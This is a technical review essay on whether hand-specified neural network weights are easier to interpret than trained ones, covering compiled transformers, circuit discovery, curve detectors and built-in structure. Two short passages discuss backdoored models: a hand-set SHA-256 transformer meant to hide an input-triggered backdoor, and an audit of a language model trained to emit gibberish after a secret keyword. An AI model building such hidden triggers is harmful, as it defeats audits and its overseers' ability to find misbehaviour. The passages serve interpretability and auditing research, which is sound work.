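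Goworek and colleagues removed this help. They gave Opus 5.5 and Astra the weights of Astra's Breakout network and the rules of the game, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. The models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The models could also reproduce the network when they knew nothing about the game. They worked out from the weights that the inputs formed a 10×10 grid, and Opus also identified the ball and the paddle.

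The same method worked on weaker written networks, including two that scored only 14 and 1 points, and the programs reproduced their flaws. This is strong evidence that the networks are interpretable in the sense that a reader can predict what they will do, including their mistakes. The reader also did not need to be capable of designing the network. GPT-5.6 Sol could not write a strong Breakout network, but it translated Astra's without error.

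The test lacks a trained Breakout network as a control. Goworek and colleagues did ask Astra to interpret networks they had trained on other games, but only from the raw weights and without tools. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra identified all nine holes and the game itself in all three runs, but not that the player hits a mole by choosing the action that normally does nothing. In a game with a falling asteroid, it correctly described the movement and the goal but did not identify that the spaceship fires the bullets. Most of what Astra recovered was in the first layer, where large weights mark the cells in which objects appeared during training. A person can see the same pattern in a simple heatmap.

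Astra therefore understood the written network completely and the trained networks only in part. But the readers of the written network had Python and the game's rules, while the reader of the trained networks had neither, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how the weights were set.

### Constructed and learned weights in WEBench

A much larger set of results seems to favour hand-specified weights even more clearly. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) introduced WEBench, a benchmark of 210 tasks in which a language model builds, changes or answers questions about small networks. The model may analyse the weights with code and run a network up to 50 times, but it may not train or fit anything. Some of the networks have constructed weights, which a program wrote, and others have learned weights.

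GPT-6 Astra passed 1,218 of 1,461 scored attempts. It passed all 478 on constructed weights, and 241 of its 243 failures were on learned weights. The other two were on a task where Astra had to write a photo classifier from the class names alone. The table divides the attempts by whether the answer also depended on real data that Astra had not seen, such as hidden photographs.

| Weights | Unseen real data | Passed | Failed |
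|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | no | 478 | 0 |
| Learned | no | 226 | 15 |
| Learned, or written from class names | yes | 514 | 228 |

None of the benchmark's tasks on constructed networks has an answer that depends on unseen data, so the benchmark cannot separate the effect of learned weights from that of harder questions. When the answer did not depend on unseen data, Astra failed only 6% of the attempts on learned weights. It passed all 448 attempts in which the weights alone determined the answer. The other 15 failures all came from tasks whose answers also depended on statistical assumptions given in the task.

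Many failures had little to do with readability. In one task, Astra had to rewrite the last layer of a dog classifier so that pairs of similar breeds became single classes. It averaged, or nearly averaged, the two breeds' weights without testing the method, and all ten networks failed. If a photograph gives one breed a score of 10 and its partner 2, the average is 6, and another class with a score of 8 wins. The inputs to this layer are never negative, so taking the larger of each pair of weights would have passed on eight of the ten networks. When the task description included this fact about the inputs, Astra found the better rule by itself and passed on eight.

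Constructed weights are also not always easy to read. One of the benchmark's generators writes a network that contains several counters and a small state machine, then shuffles and rescales the units, which hides the design. In another task, each network has about 20 units and contains six counters, and the solver must find how many steps each output takes to repeat. Two counters with periods of 4 and 6 return to their starting positions together after 12 steps, but with six counters the answer can exceed ten trillion. Astra found the periods in the weights and calculated the answer for all 20 networks without running any of them. A reader who knows what to calculate can understand such a network, but someone who just looks at the numbers probably can't.

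How easy a network is to understand also depends on the reader. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave 30 of the attempts to newer and competing models. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29, compared with 13 for GPT-6 Astra. On the 15 attempts that depended on unseen photographs, it passed 14, compared with one for the older model. The researchers had picked attempts on which the older model did badly, so these numbers exaggerate the improvement. But much of the difficulty with learned weights was clearly specific to that model.

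### Authorship, sparseness or an easy task

A network with hand-specified weights may be readable because someone chose each weight for a reason, because it is small and sparse, or because its task has a simple algorithm. In most of these experiments, all three are true.

How easy a trained network is to understand depends on its task. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers in the usual way and tried to translate them into short programs. They first rewrote each network as an equivalent but often very large program, then removed the parts that had little effect. They counted a translation as successful if it matched the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs.

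This worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a trained network could handle inputs longer than any in training, and for none of the other three. On a second set of tasks, recognising formal languages, it worked for nine of the 14 languages on which a trained network could handle longer inputs, and for none of the other three. For one network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the first translation had more than 16 million lines and the final one had three. A network that sorts numbers turned out to work by finding the smallest number larger than the current one.

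Gradient training can therefore produce readable networks when a task has a simple algorithm and training finds it. The hand-specified Breakout networks still have an advantage, because their translations matched in every state tested and one model produced them in about four minutes. Huang and colleagues needed a special method that itself used training, and they accepted up to 10% disagreement.

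Sparseness also makes learned networks easier to understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights in trained language models. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. For example, one weight mattered when the current word was "import" or "from". They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. For a rule to count as good, this had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect on the model's error, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to work on new text.

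| Trained model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of computer code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of short stories, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The code model comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which also found readable groups of connections in such trained networks. The two story models give the best comparison because they differ mainly in sparseness. The sparse one did about six times as well, but most of its nonzero weights still had no reliable rule. A reader also learns from a rule only when a weight matters, not what it does there. Nobody has applied this test to hand-specified networks.

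The results of Mehta and colleagues also show that a designer's involvement is not enough to make a network easy to understand. Language models produced all the networks and features, but the descriptions lost very little on arithmetic, somewhat more on language, and most of the improvement over Gabor filters in vision. In the experiment with spoken stories, the descriptions lost the most for versions that relied on long word lists, because a 200-word description can mention a long list but has no room to reproduce it.

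A designer reliably adds documentation, naming the parts in the code and explaining what each is for, so readers don't have to work it out. This helps when the notes are correct, but the benefit comes from the notes as much as from the weights. To test whether hand-specified weights are easier to understand without notes, researchers could take the hand-specified and trained adders from AdderBoard, some of which have fewer than 100 parameters, remove all notes, shuffle the units and give both kinds to the same readers.

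### Language models as readers and judges

Language models can process far more weights than people have time to read, and some of the tests above don't rely on the models' judgments. A program can check whether a rebuilt network reproduces the original's errors, or count the states in which a translation of the Breakout network chooses the same move as the original. Results that depend on a model's own descriptions or judgments are less certain.

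*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) showed how such descriptions can go wrong. Ahmed gave Opus 5.5 all the weights of small trained image networks, about 125,000 numbers each, without tools or class names. Opus correctly inferred that one network had been trained for about three steps. It used a stored average that starts at 1 and keeps nine-tenths of its value at each step, so the average falls to about 0.73 after three steps if little is added.

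Opus was much less reliable about what the networks had learned. When it read a network trained on CIFAR-10, it noticed that the last layer divides the ten outputs into two groups, vehicles and animals. Ahmed then rearranged the outputs without changing how the network works. Opus found the same two groups in the weights at their new positions, but it named the classes from its memory of the dataset's standard order, so its interpretations of all nine pairs of classes were wrong.

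Opus made a similar mistake with a satellite-image network that was 99.57% accurate. It found a feature that responds to green areas and correctly linked it to one output. That output stands for trees, but Opus called it "frog" because it had decided, with 70% confidence, that the network recognised animals. It was also 80% to 85% confident that networks trained on Japanese characters recognised handwritten digits.

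Most of these results come from a single run, and following 125,000 weights by hand may be too much for any reader. But the results show that a correct answer about a famous dataset or algorithm is weak evidence that a model has understood the weights.

An audit can also reach the correct verdict with a wrong explanation, which would go unnoticed if only the verdict were recorded. Goworek and colleagues trained a small language model to write gibberish after a secret keyword. Given the weights of this model and a normal one, Astra identified the altered model in all ten trials. But it mistook some rarely used tokens for the keyword. These tokens had unusual weights, probably because the model was trained to write gibberish.

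The choice of judge can also change the numbers. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried four language models for writing their rules, the share of interpretable weights differed by up to 30 percentage points, although the sparse models always had a higher share. Comparisons between networks are therefore more reliable than absolute rates, provided the same judge assesses all of them. In the rebuild tests on the exact tasks, Opus 5.5 wrote the original networks, described them and rebuilt them, so its own habits may have helped it rebuild them. A rebuild by a model from another company would be a stricter test.

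The rebuild and translation tests used only language models, and their success is also weak evidence that people would understand the same descriptions. Fresh Opus sessions could turn the 197-word description of the sound features into working code, although it includes phrases such as "8-harmonic log-comb pitch salience". A specialist in hearing might manage this with some effort, but most readers could not. How well people can predict the behaviour of hand-specified networks has not yet been measured.

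## Compiled networks as known answers for interpretability methods

The rebuild tests measured whether a reader can understand a network that a designer wrote. Researchers also use hand-specified weights to check the interpretability methods they apply to trained networks. They usually have no known correct explanation of a trained network to compare a method's output with. If they run the method on a compiled network instead, they can compare its output with the source program, which specifies what every part of the network does.

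When the correct explanation of a network is unknown, the choice of test can determine whether a proposed explanation seems right. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* examines this problem for circuits, the small sets of parts that researchers believe carry out a given task inside a trained network. The usual test disables everything outside the circuit and measures whether the network can still do the task. The post lists six ways in which such tests differ and applies the variants to three published circuits. The scores depended heavily on these details, and two of the circuits scored much lower on faithfulness than their discoverers had reported.

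### A programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which allows only programs that a transformer could carry out. For example, a RASP program cannot repeat a step until some condition holds, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The program can change the value at each position separately, as a transformer's feed-forward layers do. To move information between positions, it uses two operations modelled on attention. *Select* marks the pairs of positions that meet a condition. For each position, *aggregate* then averages some quantity over the positions paired with it.

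This short program finds what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

is_x = 1 if tokens == "x" else 0
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(so_far, is_x)

The indices are the positions, counted from 0. On the four tokens x, a, c, x, the program gives:

| Position | Token | is_x | Positions marked by select | fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
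| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2/4 = 1/2 |

If select instead marks every position that holds the same token as the current one, counting the marks shows how often that token occurs, which for "hello" gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. Weiss and colleagues also wrote programs that sort a sequence and check whether brackets balance. A program's structure shows how many layers and attention heads are enough for its task.

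Weiss and colleagues then trained transformers to see whether the programs were realistic. One task was to count, for each token, how many different tokens occur as often as it does. A two-layer network reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention patterns resembled the program's, but training had rewarded it for matching those patterns as well as for correct answers. They report that training on a task alone occasionally finds the program's solution.

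### From program to weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out which layers and heads a program needs, but did not supply a tool that fills in the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built one, a compiler called Tracr. It first traces which operations depend on which others and lists every value each variable can take. It then translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-made parts. Operations on single positions become layers of ReLU units, and each pair of select and aggregate becomes an attention head. Finally, Tracr assigns the parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on, and assembles the weight matrices.

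Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others. For the program above, the stream has 14 numbers per token. Twelve hold the token's identity, its position, and a constant 1 that serves as a bias. The other two hold is_x and the fraction.

An ordinary layer reads the direction for "x" and writes 1 to is_x wherever that token occurs. In the next attention layer, the query at position 2 gives the same high score to positions 0, 1 and 2 and a much lower score to position 3. Converting the scores into shares gives each of the first three positions a third. The value matrix copies is_x into the direction for the fraction, so the result is (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3, as in the table. The network has two more layers that do nothing, because Tracr's transformers always alternate attention with ordinary layers.

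Tracr also puts a start marker before the input, so that an attention head can attend to the marker when `select` marks no positions. The grammar checker in *Hard-Coding Neural Computation* uses a start marker in the same way.

Tracr can compile all the tasks in the RASP paper, although Lindner and colleagues had to rewrite some of the programs. Larger programs are harder to compile. *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* reports problems with using Tracr to build a transformer that computes SHA-256. Tracr does not support some useful operations, such as combining two selections with "or". Rounding errors also made ones and zeros impossible to tell apart with more than about 400 tokens, and SHA-256 works on blocks of 512 bits. The author set the weights by hand instead.

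That network was meant to be part of a hidden backdoor, a change that makes a transformer misbehave on secret inputs. A network could compute the SHA-256 hash of its input and misbehave only if the hash equals a stored number. A reader with the answer key could then understand every weight and still have no practical way to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

### Fitting more features into fewer directions

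Trained networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and it is a major reason why trained networks are hard to interpret.

Three features can share two dimensions, for example, if their directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. When only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the reading along its direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −1/2. A ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, so all three values are correct. When the first two features are both active with a value of 1, the reading for each is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely active together.

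Lindner and colleagues used Tracr to study this in a network whose features they knew. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix W that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. Every layer reads from the smaller stream and writes to it through W. The training minimised

error in the output + Σ (difference from the original network's output at each layer)²

so W had to preserve the steps of the computation as well as the answer. The network for the fraction of "x" tokens worked about as well with six dimensions as with the original 14, and got worse with fewer than six.

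With eight dimensions, the variables that the program needs mostly had their own directions. The compressed network dropped the directions for "a", "b" and "c", which make no difference to the answer. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method that keeps whatever varies most, did not separate useful features from useless ones in this way. The positions had overlapping directions, as theory predicts, because each token has only one position. The direction for is_x also overlapped with the one for the token "x". Those two are active together, but they carry nearly the same information, so confusing them causes little error. Earlier studies of superposition had used simpler networks without such dependent variables.

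A second program sorts numbers by counting, for each one, how many others are smaller, and moving it to that place. For 30, 10, 20 the places are 2, 0 and 1. The compiled network stores a place as a row of zeros with a single 1, so place 2 is (0, 0, 1). After compression the network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would be a perfect match. It had apparently begun to store each place as a single number. Even this restricted kind of training had changed the method, so the program no longer described exactly how the network worked, which is a problem for the whole approach.

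### Testing a circuit finder

Compiled networks are well suited to testing automated circuit discovery. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, a method that treats a network as a graph and works backwards from the output, removing one connection at a time. If the output changes by less than a threshold τ, the connection stays out. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit. Because the true connections in a Tracr network are known, a program can count how many of them ACDC found and how many false ones it included.

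ACDC did badly on both Tracr networks in the study when Conmy and colleagues removed a connection by replacing its signal with the signal from a different input, as they had in the main tests. When they replaced it with zero instead, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold above 0.

The program for the fraction of "x" tokens suggests a likely reason. Its attention depends only on positions, which are the same for any two inputs of the same length. Replacing a position signal with the one from another input therefore changes nothing, so ACDC removes a connection that the program needs. Setting the signal to zero disrupts the attention, so ACDC keeps the connection. Zero is also a natural "off" value in a compiled network, but it may never occur in a trained network.

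For trained language models, Conmy and colleagues had to test ACDC against circuits that people had found by hand. ACDC matched one of these circuits well under one measure of the change in output, but did worse on another circuit under a similar measure. It also tended to miss parts that work against the correct answer. However, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* found two of the hand-found circuits, including the one ACDC matched well, to be less faithful than reported. When ACDC disagrees with a hand-found circuit, the error could therefore be in either, whereas on a compiled network the circuit is known, so the error must be in ACDC's result.

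### Handwritten curve detectors

Researchers can also start with a trained network. They write down what they think part of it does, set new weights from that description alone, and compare the result with the learned part. A group at OpenAI did this for the curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten such neurons in one of its layers. Each responds most to curves at one angle and less as the curve turns away from that angle. For one neuron, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. The images that activated it most were nearly all curves at the right angle, and those that inhibited it most were curves at very different angles. The group also drew artificial curves to vary the angle and radius precisely. They expected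 the study to take a week, but it took months.

Early layers of the network respond to edges, later layers combine edges into lines and slight curves, and the curve detectors combine those into curves. To detect an arch, a neuron can have positive weights for a rising line on the left, a level line at the top and a falling line on the right. Rotating these weights gives a detector for another angle, so one rule describes the whole family of detectors.

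Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, calls the rewritten version a "clean room reimplementation". A small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, about 50,000 parameters, without copying the learned weights. According to *Curve Circuits* (2021), by the same group, the handwritten neurons responded to artificial curves of various angles and radii much as the learned ones do. Their responses were less robust to changes in colour and texture, which have little effect on the learned detectors.

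Setting 50,000 weights by hand is a demanding test of an explanation because it requires deciding what each layer does. A description such as "these neurons detect curves" may sound right and still leave out most of the mechanism. If a step is missing or wrong, the handwritten neurons will probably respond differently from the learned ones. The failure with colour and texture is useful because it shows where the explanation was incomplete.

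Tests on artificial curves may not reveal every difference between handwritten and learned neurons. Cammarata and colleagues found that tiny changes in a curve's angle or radius could change a learned neuron's response dramatically. A handwritten neuron could match the general shape of the response and miss these irregularities. Individual neurons also may not be the best units for an explanation. They leave gaps between their preferred angles, which other neurons partly fill. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) finds that one group of directions in the same network represents all the angles continuously, while each neuron covers only part of the range. Successful handwritten neurons show that an explanation works, but a simpler one may exist.

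### How much a replacement has to recover

A stronger test puts the handwritten part into the trained network. As Neel Nanda notes in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, the OpenAI group did this with the curve neurons and compared the network's performance. The usual measure is the share of the loss in performance that the replacement makes up:

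recovery = (with replacement − with part removed) / (original − with part removed)

Suppose a network classifies 70% of images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 60% without its curve detectors and is 65% when handwritten ones replace them. The handwritten detectors then recover (65 − 60)/(70 − 60), or 50%, of the lost accuracy.

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's behavior an explanation must account for. In the debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a defender of the field gives the example of an attention head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses the repetition of earlier words. That description accounts for 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version accounts for 30% to 40%. A critic replies that such percentages can be high even if the explanation leaves out everything difficult. On such a scale, GPT-2 Small is most of the way to GPT-4, because grammar and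 common words account for most of the score. The critic roughly estimates that an explanation of GPT-4 that scored below 98% would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5.

The defender answers that the important differences between those models occur in a few crucial places in the text, so an average over all text can mislead. Any replacement also disturbs the rest of the network, which was trained with the original part, and this may cause some of the shortfall. Retraining the other layers around the replacement could remove the disturbance, but those layers might also learn to compensate for a wrong explanation.

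For curve detectors, a moderate recovery is good evidence that the explanation is at least partly right, because a wrong explanation would be unlikely to help the network at all. It is much weaker evidence that those neurons do nothing else, which is what anyone trying to rule out hidden behaviour needs to show.

### Are compiled networks too tidy?

The main objection to testing methods on compiled networks is that trained networks look very different. Most weights in a Tracr network are zero, and each variable has its own directions. Tracr's transformers also lack layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most language models use. A method that examined one direction at a time could work perfectly on a Tracr network and fail on a trained one, where features overlap. Nobody can compile a good language model either, because nobody can write the program. Lindner and colleagues accept this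 and call such tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

Testing a method on compiled networks needs care even as a minimum bar, because success or failure may be due to the networks' peculiarities. ACDC first failed on compiled networks with a setting that worked well on one circuit in a trained model, and rejecting the method at that point would have been a mistake.

InterpBench, a benchmark that Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, aims to make the test cases more realistic while keeping their correct answers known. Its networks get their weights from gradient training, which also forces them to follow a given program by swapping signals between two inputs. For example, if the program above runs on "xacx" but takes is_x from "xxxx", its last answer changes from 1/2 to 1. The network must also answer 1 when the part assigned to is_x takes its signal from "xxxx". Training also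 penalizes the network if swapping signals outside the intended circuit changes the output.

The resulting weights are denser and less orderly than Tracr's, but the circuit is still known. This answers the complaint about sparse weights better than the complaint about orderly algorithms, because the networks still follow a program that a person chose. A network trained only on the task might have used a messier method. The known circuit is also accurate only to the extent that training made the network follow it, whereas a compiled network follows its program by construction.

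Networks written by language models could provide more varied test cases. Goworek and colleagues suggest using them, but say that their relevance to trained networks has yet to be established. These networks differ in how closely they resemble programs. Astra's Breakout network has on/off units, which allow a translation into rules that holds even for impossible board positions. The decision units in a network by Claude Opus 5.5 have much smaller weights, about 3 in size, and an exact translation into rules holds only for positions that can occur in a game. A set of tests with increasing disorder, such as the shuffled and rescaled units in WEBench, could show at what point a method stops working.

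### Training networks to be readable

A different response is to make trained networks more like compiled ones. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen restricted a transformer so that a fixed procedure could turn it into Python code after training. As in Tracr, each part writes to its own place in the residual stream. Each attention head reads only a few chosen variables and looks at a single position. Gradient-based training requires choices that can change gradually, so it starts with probabilities over the options and settles on one for each part.

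On small algorithmic problems and some simple language tasks, these networks performed about as well as ordinary transformers of similar size. They fell further behind on longer inputs, where training must get more all-or-nothing choices right. This approach is the reverse of compilation, because training finds the program from examples and the designer specifies only the form it must take.

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) placed a looser restriction on models trained on Python code, requiring all but a small fraction of their weights to be zero during training. The researchers then removed as much of each network as they could while keeping its ability to do a particular task. When the models predicted text equally well, the circuits left in the sparse ones were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks.

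One circuit, learned in training rather than written by hand, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer produces one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. In RASP, this would be a select followed by an aggregate.

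By the paper's estimate, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models with similar abilities. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights, and frontier language models are far larger. Small circuits for chosen tasks also don't make the whole network easy to read, since Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found no reliable rule for most single weights in a sparse code model.

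The circuits also may not describe what the full network does. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises the objection that once most of a network is gone, the rest may solve the task by a route that the full network does not use. A commenter on the post recommends a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which parts to switch off to try to make the proposed circuit fail. The adversary must make one choice for a whole batch of examples, because otherwise it could break even a correct circuit by exploiting random noise. Researchers could first try this test on compiled networks, where they know which circuits should pass.

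## Partial built-in structure: convolution, fixed filters and symmetry

Most successful networks are closer to fully learned than to fully hand-specified. Designers fix part of the structure, and training finds the rest. Researchers have measured how the benefit of this partial structure changes with dataset size. Studies of fully hand-specified networks have rarely tested this.

### Convolution as tied and zeroed weights

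A convolutional layer slides a small filter over an image and computes one output at each position. d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, illustrate this with an image of 4×4 pixels and a filter of 3×3. The filter fits in four positions, so the layer has four outputs. A fully connected layer of the same size would have a weight from each of the 16 pixels to each output, or 64 in all. If the filter's nine weights are a to i, the convolutional layer is the same layer with these settings:

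| Output | Pixels in row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | a b c 0 | d e f 0 | g h i 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| top right | 0 a b c | 0 d e f | 0 g h i | 0 0 0 0 |
| bottom left | 0 0 0 0 | a b c 0 | d e f 0 | g h i 0 |
| bottom right | 0 0 0 0 | 0 a b c | 0 d e f | 0 g h i |

The designer has fixed 28 of the 64 weights at zero and tied the other 36 in nine groups, so training has to find only nine numbers. The designer chose the zeros on the assumption that nearby pixels belong together, and the ties on the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The reduction in weights grows quickly with the size of the layer. A layer that applies 64 such filters to a 32×32-pixel colour photograph has 1,728 weights, while a fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would have about 201 million.

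### How many examples the ties save

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how many examples it needs, as explained in the discussion of the Occam bound. A fully connected network can also represent anything a convolutional one can, if its weights are set as in the table. If the convolutional network needs fewer examples, the reason must therefore be how training searches for weights. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that the difference in examples needed can be very large.

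Their simplest example uses lists of d numbers that are all zero except one, which is +1 or −1. The label is the sign of that number. If a fully connected network starts from random Gaussian weights and learns by plain gradient descent, training works the same way in any rotated coordinate system, so the network's prediction for a new input depends only on that input's dot products with the training inputs. If the nonzero number is in a position that no training example used, all these products are zero whatever its sign, and the prediction is no better than chance. The network therefore needs training examples that cover most of the positions. A filter that applies one shared weight at every position can learn the rule from a single example.

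In the main theorem, the task is to decide, given 2d random Gaussian numbers, whether the squares of the first d sum to more than the squares of the last d. A fully connected network needs a number of examples proportional to d², while a two-layer convolutional network needs a number that does not depend on d. The fully connected network needs more because it treats all rotated coordinate systems alike, so it must in effect learn every rotated version of the task, and specifying one rotation in d dimensions takes about d²/2 numbers.

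This result holds for fully connected networks of any depth and width, and for training with momentum or a penalty on squared weights. It doesn't cover Adam, which treats each coordinate separately. But Adam still makes no use of which pixels are neighbours, because shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change how well it learns. Li and colleagues use this in a second task, where the learner sees a row of d pixels with two lit and must decide whether the lit pixels are adjacent or have a gap between them. A learner that ignores the order of the pixels needs at least d/10 examples to reduce its error to 25%, which is 100 examples for a row of 1,000 pixels. A suitable convolutional network that fits the examples needs only seven to be completely right with 95% confidence.

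The theorems compare fully connected networks with small convolutional networks whose architecture suits the task. They mostly assume that some procedure can find a convolutional network that fits the examples, although for the sum-of-squares task gradient descent on the second layer is enough. Li and colleagues also found a clear gap between the two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 photographs, which are not Gaussian, when the label was which of two colour channels was stronger.

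The lower bounds also depend on random starting weights that favour no direction or position. A designer who chooses the starting weights can avoid these bounds without restricting what the network can learn later.

### Moving convolutional weights into a free network

d'Ascoli and colleagues tested something close to this. They trained a convolutional network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes through the data. At various points along the way, they copied it into a fully connected network, writing out all the zeros and repeated weights as in the table above. They then trained the copy for another 100 passes with every weight free to change.

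| Start of the fully connected network | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 55–58% |
| Convolutional layout with untrained, random filters | 62.5% |
| Convolutional network after about 20 passes | above 72% |
| Convolutional network after all 150 passes | about 72% |

The convolutional network reached about 72%. In the second row, the starting weights contain nothing learned from data. The designer chose only which weights start at zero and which start equal, and this added about five points even though training could undo both choices. Training left most of the layout intact. Weights that started at zero never made up more than 8% of the norm of all the weights, compared with 97% for the same positions in a network trained from ordinary random weights.

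The best results came from enforcing the structure for a while and then releasing it. The freed weights learned faint silhouettes of whole objects, which were useless by themselves but improved accuracy when combined with the filters. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the constraints help mainly early in training, by steering it away from poor solutions. Similarly, in the Game of Life, good weights existed but training seldom reached them from a random start. By contrast, the game-playing networks written by language models lost their skill in the first update. The method isn't practical, because the fully connected copy is enormous.

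### Fixed filters on small sets of photographs

A designer can go further and choose the values in the filters as well. A scattering network does this with wavelets, short wave patterns that each have one angle and one scale. For an image x and a wavelet ψ, it computes

|x ∗ ψ| ∗ φ

where ∗ means sliding a filter over the image and φ is a local average. The result measures how much striped texture of that angle and width each part of the image contains, and changes little if the image shifts slightly. The network then applies a second set of wavelets to the first responses before averaging, to recover detail that the averaging would remove. With two scales and eight angles, this gives 1 + 16 + 64 = 81 numbers per colour at each location. No weight in this part comes from data. A trained network then classifies the image from these numbers.

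*Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021) compared several versions on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of training images. All the versions with wavelets have the same type of trained network on top. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| First layers | 100 images | 500 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wavelets, fixed | 43.2 | 61.7 | 68.2 | 92.3 |
| Standard wavelets, four settings of each trained | 43.6 | 63.1 | 70.1 | 93.6 |
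| Standard wavelets, every pixel trained | 39.2 | 54.1 | 57.6 | 93.0 |
| Randomly chosen wavelets, fixed | 32.1 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 85.4 |
| Ordinary network, all filters learned | 38.8 | 63.0 | 71.4 | 96.8 |

With 100 training images, the fixed wavelets were about four points more accurate than learned filters. With 500 they were slightly less accurate, and with all 50,000 they were more than four points less accurate. Training every pixel of the wavelets reduced accuracy by about ten points at 1,000 images but raised it slightly at 50,000. The best compromise among the wavelet networks was to train only each wavelet's width, angle, frequency and elongation.

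The filters in the fourth row are badly designed. They are also wavelets, but with random angles and scales, and they performed worse than learned filters at every training set size, including 100 images.

Whether fixed wavelets keep their advantage also depends on how well the competing network is trained. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko, 2017) found that with 1,000 training images, a network with fixed wavelets reached 62.0% accuracy, against 60.0% for an ordinary network. By 2021, the same kind of ordinary network, trained with stronger automatic distortions of the images, reached 71.4% with 1,000 images, and the wavelets no longer had a lead.

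On photographs of materials such as cloth or wood, which differ mainly in texture, the wavelets did much better. *Parametric Scattering Networks* reports 68.8% for fixed wavelets and 51.2% for the ordinary network with 1,188 training images. Wavelets suit this task because they measure texture directly.

Fixed filters don't always reduce accuracy much when data are plentiful. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, Oyallon and colleagues reached 68.7% accuracy with fixed wavelets feeding into a trained network, compared with 68.9% for a fully trained network with a similar number of parameters. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) replaced all the spatial filters in a modern network with copies of eight idealized ones, derived from a mathematical theory of vision, and froze them. The network reached 82.5% on ImageNet, within about a quarter of a percentage point of the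 fully trainable version. However, researchers had first found the eight types by examining trained networks, so the knowledge built into these filters originally came from data. Training also set the weights that combine the filters' outputs.

### Starting values that imitate trained attention

The vision transformer has less built-in structure than a convolutional network. It cuts an image into small square patches, treats each one as a token and has to learn from data that neighbouring patches belong together, so it does poorly on small datasets. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, looked at the weights of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and saw a simple pattern. The product of the query and key matrices was roughly a positive multiple of the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The product of the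 value matrix and the matrix that returns the result to the residual stream was roughly a negative multiple. They therefore started new networks with

query × key ≈ 0.7 Z₁ + 0.7 I
value × output ≈ 0.4 Z₂ − 0.4 I

where Z₁ and Z₂ are random matrices. The first line makes each patch attend most to patches with similar vectors. These include a code for position, so attention favours the patch itself and its neighbours. The minus sign in the second line subtracts some of what attention gathers, which Trockman and Kolter suggest works a little like an edge detector. The usual sign, plus, gave lower accuracy.

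| Dataset | Usual start | Imitated start |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.1% | 90.8% |
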